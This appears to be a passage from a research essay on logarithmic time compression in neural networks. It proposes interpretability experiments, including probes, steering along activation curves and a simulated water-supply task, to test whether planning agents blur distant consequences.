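Researchers have also designed networks with a logarithmic timeline of the past, which lets us see the benefits and drawbacks of the compression. Zoran Tiganj, Marc Howard and colleagues built one from the Laplace account of memory. In *Representing Latent Dimensions Using Compressed Number Lines*, Maini, Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues gave it 50 units that respond at logarithmically spaced times, from 5 to 20,000 steps after an event. The network had to learn the delay from event A to event B from three examples. The table compares the average error of its best guess, in steps, with that of two conventional memory networks.

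| Network | Delay of 50 | Delay of 500 | Delay of 5,000 | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed timeline | 2 | 19 | 249 | 51 |
| Legendre memory unit (LMU) | 0 | 0 | 5,001 | 12,610 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 11 | 764 | 12,560 | 17,217 |

The compressed network's error stayed at 4–5% of the delay, roughly as Weber's law predicts. The network represents distant times less precisely because of how it spaces them, but that spacing also lets it cover a very wide range with very few trained parameters. The LMU was exact at the two shorter delays and failed at the longest.

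The compressed network was also more precise than the spacing of its units might suggest. Each unit peaks about 18% later than the one before, but the output layer can locate an event between two peaks by combining several overlapping units. The lower precision for late events didn't make the network neglect them, because its training didn't discount them.

*Gradual Forgetting* (Dickson and Tiganj, 2025) applied the same kind of timeline to the input of a small, 124-million-parameter language model. The model received the latest 256 tokens in full and 53 blended summaries of older text, which reached back about 8,000 tokens. The further back a summary reached, the more text it averaged over. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23.56, compared with 25.48 for an otherwise identical model that used the 53 places for ordinary tokens.

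Blurred access to distant text was therefore more useful than exact access to slightly more recent text. Dickson and Tiganj didn't compare their model with one that read all 8,000 tokens in full, so the results don't show how much the blurring hurt performance. A model that read everything in full would have to compare roughly 750 times as many pairs of tokens in each layer. Blurred summaries would also be poor for retrieving an exact name or number from thousands of tokens earlier.

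### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Game-playing networks can represent future moves without running an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero's network, which can suggest a move without search. They changed each position slightly so that the best move no longer worked, then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying had unusually large effects at certain squares involved in later moves of the best line. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

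A probe could predict a chess network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, but only in positions where the network found a single best line. Accuracy at one distance can't show whether precision declines with distance. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Diogo Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions. Even if later moves had a weaker effect, that would not show that the network represents them less precisely. They may matter less to the current choice, or be harder to predict because the opponent has more ways to deviate.

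Sokoban is a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so an early mistake may ruin a level. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined an agent that had learned to play it without being given a planning procedure. For each square, linear probes could decode which way the agent would next move there and which way it would next push a box from there. Changing these representations changed the agent's route, so the agent uses them. The plans improved as the agent did more internal computation before moving.

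These labels give a direction for each square but no time, so a push due in 3 steps gets the same kind of label as one due in 30. A plan stored this way doesn't need a timeline, compressed or not. The agent could still make more mistakes about the later parts of its plan, but an average over all squares wouldn't show this.

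## How could interpretability test whether a planning agent blurs distant consequences?

Researchers could measure how an agent spaces time horizons internally, how well it separates neighbouring ones, and whether altering its internal horizon changes its choices. They could then place the same harm at different delays in a long task. Several groups have tried parts of the first three steps on short prompts. The long-task test is still a proposal, and nobody seems to have run the whole sequence on one model.

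The closest precedent is Cacioli's study of numbers, durations and distances. For each of four tests, Cacioli stated in advance what result would count as a refutation. A linear geometry, for example, would have refuted Weber's law. Stating this in advance matters because a theory of compression is easy to rescue once the results are in. Precision did not fall consistently with magnitude, as the theory predicted. An adjusted measure did fit the theory, but Cacioli labelled this finding exploratory because the success criterion didn't include the adjustment.

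### Horizons on which the curves disagree

The test should use horizons for which logarithmic, linear and purely ordered scales predict different spacing. Gupta and Shenk's ten horizons mostly don't meet this requirement. A good choice is to compare the gap between 10 and 20 years with the gap between 100 and 110 years. Both pairs are ten years apart and differ by one digit, so neither a linear scale nor the amount of changed text would make one gap larger than the other. The table shows how much of the distance from 10 to 110 years each gap should take up on each scale.

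| Gap | Logarithmic | Square root | Linear | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 years | 29% | 18% | 10% | 33% |
| 20 to 100 years | 67% | 75% | 80% | 33% |
| 100 to 110 years | 4% | 7% | 10% | 33% |

In base-10 logarithms, the first gap is 0.30 and the last is 0.04. If a model spaced the two pairs equally, that would count against logarithmic compression.

A larger set of horizons could better separate order from duration. With horizons of 1, 10, 20, 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 and 500 years, rank explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm, compared with 99% in the existing set. Researchers should also fit each curve to some horizons and use it to predict others. For example, 37 years should fall 57% of the way from the average for 10 years to the average for 100 years if the scale is logarithmic, and 30% of the way if it is linear. If a model has learned only the order of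 a few familiar phrases, it is unclear where 37 years would fall. Predicting new horizons would also be a fairer test of S-curves and bent lines, which can easily fit ten points because they have extra parameters.

Sampling noise can hide compression. Even if a model's true averages for 100 and 110 years were identical, averages over a few hundred sentences would lie some distance apart, and this error inflates small gaps the most. One remedy is to split the scenarios into halves A and B and estimate the squared distance as

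$$\left(\bar h^{A}_{110}-\bar h^{A}_{100}\right)\cdot\left(\bar h^{B}_{110}-\bar h^{B}_{100}\right)$$

where $\bar h$ is an average activation. The errors in the two halves are independent, so this estimate averages zero when there is no real difference.

The prompts should state when a consequence of an action occurs, as in "If the city uses this lining, the pipes will leak lead in 100 years", and they should vary the units. If a time's position in the network's representation depends on duration, "24 months" should coincide with "2 years". If it depends mainly on the number, "20 months" will lie close to "20 years". Mráz and Shenk used day counts such as "in 365 days" to avoid the associations of "in a year", but they measured choices, not the spacing between represented times.

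The test also needs to vary the wording of its prompts. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) reports that some models with perfect accuracy on conversational prompts about time limits were 25 to 62 percentage points less accurate on reworded prompts with the same meaning. A logarithmic pattern that appears with only one sentence template would therefore be weak evidence.

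### Comparing the gap with the spread

To measure resolution, researchers need to know how much the activations vary between sentences with the same horizon. Along one direction, the usual measure divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation around them:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the positions of sentences about the same horizon have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is about 2.3 years at a horizon of 10 years. Then 10 and 20 years are 3.0 standard deviations apart, and a cutoff halfway between them classifies 93% of sentences correctly. 100 and 110 years are 0.41 standard deviations apart, so accuracy falls to 58%.

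Suppose instead that the spread is 2.3 years at every horizon. Both pairs are then 4.3 standard deviations apart, and accuracy is above 98% for each. The averages could have the same logarithmic spacing in both cases, so separating 100 from 110 years as reliably as 10 from 20 would count against blur even if a model's averages were compressed.

Gupta and Shenk's results allow a rough estimate of how finely a model distinguishes time horizons. Along the probe's direction, their short-horizon and long-horizon sentences were about 5 standard deviations apart, which fits the probes' 99% accuracy. (They also describe the spread within each group as larger than the separation, which can't be true of the same measurement.) A typical short phrase meant about a day and a typical long one a decade or two, a ratio of roughly 5,000. If the direction were exactly logarithmic, a tenfold difference would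 be about 1.4 standard deviations, and the difference between 100 and 110 years about 0.06. The probe could then tell from one sentence which of those two horizons it described 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This probably understates the resolution, because the spread within the long group includes real differences, such as that between "next year" and "in fifty years".

A later layer can also combine many directions. The best linear readout has

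$$d'^2 = \Delta\mu^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average vectors and $\Sigma$ describes how the entries vary together. If the logarithmic direction separates 100 from 110 years by 0.41 standard deviations and an independent code for digits separates them by 4, together they separate them by 4.02. Researchers should therefore train a probe directly on 100 against 110 years before they conclude that the network has blurred the two.

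Researchers should probe the activations at the point where the model is about to choose, since a probe at the number itself could simply detect "110". They should also test the probe on scenarios that weren't in its training data. Gupta and Shenk's graded set repeats many scenarios, so a random split would put some of them in both the training and test data.

### Changing the delay and measuring the price

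The next step is to alter the model's internal horizon and measure how far its indifference point moves. This works only if the model makes orderly choices, because otherwise its indifference point would mean little. In Tak and colleagues' tests, most models, including several that reasoned step by step, did not change their choices with delay and payment in the way that discounting predicts.

Suppose a model gives up one dollar now only for at least $1 + 0.1t$ dollars in $t$ years, which is 2 dollars for a 10-year wait and 11 dollars for a 100-year wait. Researchers could measure how its activations change when the delay stated in a prompt goes from 10 to 20 years, then add that change to its activations on a prompt with a 100-year delay. This should raise the required payment to 12 dollars if the model represents delay on a linear scale, because the change adds ten years, and to 21 dollars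 if the scale is logarithmic, because the change doubles the delay.

| Delay in the prompt | Change added | Price if the scale is linear | Price if the scale is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years ($2 normally) | from 100 to 110 years | $3.00 | $2.10 |
| 100 years ($11 normally) | from 10 to 20 years | $12.00 | $21.00 |

If the prices matched the linear column, that would be evidence against a compressed scale in the part of the network that affects choice. If they shifted no more than they do after a random change of the same size, the model probably doesn't use that representation at that layer, or uses it in a way the intervention can't affect.

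Mráz and Shenk's experiment is the closest attempt, but their two largest delayed payments were 10 and 100 times the immediate one, so a price of $12 would have been hard to tell from $21. They varied the immediate payment from $30 to $800 while keeping the ratios fixed, which is worth copying because it reduces the influence of particular sums. The direction of the shift also matters, because a longer internal delay should raise the price, whereas their push towards "long" lowered it.

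A model might compress delays in one layer and undo the compression in another. Researchers could check this by measuring the gap between the model's representations of 10 and 20 years, and between those of 100 and 110 years, at every later layer, including layers that process an altered activation. If the two gaps became equal, later layers would have restored a linear scale. Later layers can't recover a distinction from activations that have lost it, but attention can retrieve the original digits from the prompt.

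Researchers could find out which source the model relies on by making the two conflict. They could leave "100 years" in the prompt and set the compressed coordinate to its value for 200 years. A price of $21 would mean the choice depends on the coordinate, and a price of $11 would mean it depends on something else, such as the digits. They would need to repeat this at several layers, since the layers with the clearest geometry in Cacioli's models weren't the ones where interventions had the most effect.

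### Steering along a curve

Adding a fixed vector assumes that horizons lie along a straight line. If they lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them may pass through activations that the model doesn't normally produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes a way to steer along the curve instead.

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which letter comes four after M or how old someone is. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve $s(u)$ through them, where $u$ marks the position along the curve. They then compared two ways of moving from activation $h_0$ to activation $h_1$, whose positions on the curve are $u_0$ and $u_1$:

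$$h_{\text{straight}}(x) = (1-x)h_0 + x h_1, \qquad h_{\text{curve}}(x) = s\big((1-x)u_0 + x u_1\big)$$

Both paths start at the same activations at $x = 0$ and end at the same activations at $x = 1$. The model's answers passed through neighbouring values in order along the curve, but often jumped between values that weren't neighbours along the straight path. On average, the curved path kept the model's outputs 2.8 times closer to the ones it normally produces than the straight path did. When the values were ages, the difference between the model's outputs had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the curve and 0.36 with straight-line distance.

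The curve is preferable when these two distances disagree and the experiment needs intermediate values. For example, researchers could move a model's representation of a delay half the length of the curve from 10 to 100 years, then ask the model to restate the delay. It should answer about 32 years if the scale is logarithmic and 55 if it is linear. If the answer jumped from 10 to 100, the points between them on the curve may not represent durations. Leaving some horizons out when fitting the curve would make the test stronger, although a curve fitted to too few points could miss a bend.

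A straight direction is better for changing only the delay, because substituting a point on the curve changes everything that differs between the averages, which can include the wording of the time phrase. A straight direction is also simpler when the curve hardly bends.

Gupta and Shenk mostly found no difference between the two methods. The largest difference was in Gemma2-2B with inferred horizons, where steering along the curve worked better, but their probe already gave "long" a probability of 0.93 before any steering. Because the probe has only two outputs, any split between "short" and "long" can look normal. Asking for a delay in years would be more likely to reveal unnatural paths.

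In the letter and age tasks, the steered quantity was also the answer. When a model chooses between options with different delays, the delay is an intermediate quantity that the model still has to combine with a payment or a harm. Wurgaft and colleagues leave interventions on such intermediate quantities to future work.

### The same harm at different delays

None of these steps shows whether an agent neglects distant consequences while it plans. Researchers could test this by having an agent manage a simulated town's water supply over several hundred actions. Early on, it would choose between two pipe linings. The cheaper one would poison 100 people after 10, 20, 100 or 110 years, depending on the trial, and researchers would measure the most the agent would pay for the safer one.

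The size and probability of the harm have to stay fixed as the delay changes. A longer delay normally gives people more time to find a remedy, so the documents should say that the harm is certain and that no later repair can prevent it. The population should also stay constant. The budget should expire at the end of the year, because otherwise the agent could sensibly invest the money and help more people later.

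Suppose the agent pays $100,000 on average to prevent a harm 10 years away and $25,000 to prevent the same harm 100 years away. The lower average could have several causes, each of which would lead to different behaviour.

| Cause | What repeated runs should show | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't foresee the harm | It pays $100,000 in a quarter of runs and nothing in the rest | A reminder just before the choice |
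| The agent foresees the harm but judges it uncertain | It pays about $25,000 in every run | Strong evidence that the harm is certain |
| The agent discounts the harm | It pays about $25,000 in every run | Neither a reminder nor evidence of certainty |

Blur may not lower the average price an agent will pay to prevent a harm, so detecting it requires a task in which the exact delay matters for some reason other than discounting. In another version of the task, a new treatment plant opens in year 105 and prevents any later poisoning. An agent that distinguishes the delays should pay to prevent a harm in year 100 but not one in year 110, while an agent that blurs them would treat the two alike. If an agent that failed this test succeeded when the plant opened in year 15 and the harms were due in years 10 and 20, its failure would be specific to long delays. Rios-Sialer and colleagues similarly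 set deadlines that only one payment could meet, but they leave long agent tasks to future work.

Rather than ask the agent afterwards whether it foresaw the harm, researchers could train a probe to predict the harm from the agent's activations before the agent mentions it. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes on ordinary text became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. A probe for a harm hundreds of actions away would have to beat a similar baseline.

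The test would also have to show more than that the agent has read about poisoned pipes. Two sets of documents could use exactly the same words but swap which lining is dangerous. If a probe can then detect, before the agent chooses, whether the lining the agent prefers is the dangerous one, it can't be relying on the presence of particular words.

"Distant" can also mean several things for an agent. *Large Language Models Live in Time* discusses Joe Carlsmith's suggestion that models might measure time in simulated steps, tokens or forward passes (single runs through the network), and treats all of these as reasonable candidates. None of them has to match calendar time, so researchers should vary the calendar delay separately from the number of actions. For example, one harm could occur in 100 simulated years but after only five actions, and another could occur next week but after 500 actions.

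Agents may also lose track of time for reasons unrelated to compression. *your agents are not time aware* notes that they struggle with instructions such as to finish a task in 30 minutes. The simulation could show the date at every action, and the warning about the lining should always appear the same number of tokens before the choice. Otherwise, a failure to keep time or remember the warning could be mistaken for neglect of the future.

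### Controls

Gupta and Shenk ran two of the necessary controls, shuffled labels and random directions, and both gave accuracy close to chance. But neither can show whether a probe relies on superficial cues, such as the wording of the time phrase.

Simple text baselines can test whether a probe detects more than the wording of the prompt. *What is temporal awareness?*, a page by the Temporal Awareness project, describes a code-writing test in which a model seemed to plan ahead, but the function's name and inputs predicted the supposed plan as well as the model's activations did. The project now compares every probe with a "baseline staircase" of simpler predictors. For time horizons, these could be the unit word (such as "years"), the number of digits, both together, all the words in the prompt, and the model's vectors before its first layer. The activations would be evidence that the model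 has worked something out only to the extent that they improve on the best of these predictors.

The curve fits also need a baseline. Suppose a model had only two positions, one for Gupta and Shenk's four horizons under a year and another for the six of a year or more. A logarithmic fit to those ten points would have an R² of 0.71, just above the 0.70 they required for a good fit. Their models scored well above this, but the threshold is easy to pass when the probe already separates short horizons from long ones.

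A vector that changes a different quantity, such as the number of people harmed, would be a more demanding control for interventions than a random vector. After each intervention, researchers could ask the model to restate all the facts. If both the delay and the number of victims had grown in its answer, the intervention would have changed a general representation of size and not the horizon alone.

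### Written reasoning and explicit dates

An agent with a compressed representation of time may not need to use it. In Cacioli's tests, for example, Llama compared plain digits almost perfectly despite its logarithmic geometry. An agent that writes "2136 − 2026 = 110" puts the exact delay into its own text and can refer to it in later steps.

Researchers could compare the agent's choices without written reasoning, with written reasoning, and with one number in that reasoning changed. If they changed 110 to 100 and the agent then paid for the safer lining, the written number would be controlling the choice. If the choice stayed the same, the agent might have made it before writing the reasoning. *Large Language Models Live in Time* raises this possibility and compares written reasoning to the explanations people make up for actions they have already taken.

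Explicit calculation should also leave a recognisable pattern. An agent that applies a 3% annual discount rate gives a harm in 10 years 1.34 times the weight of one in 20 years, and the ratio is the same for harms in 100 and 110 years. With the hyperbola $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is in years, which can result from discounting compressed time, the ratios are 1.91 and 1.10. An agent that doesn't discount should have a ratio of 1 for both pairs.

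Reasoning can change what an agent values as well as how precisely it handles dates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient. Researchers should therefore compare delays separately with and without written reasoning before comparing the two conditions. If the agent blurred 100 and 110 years only when it wrote nothing down, the problem would be confined to choices it makes without calculation, such as which risks to investigate.
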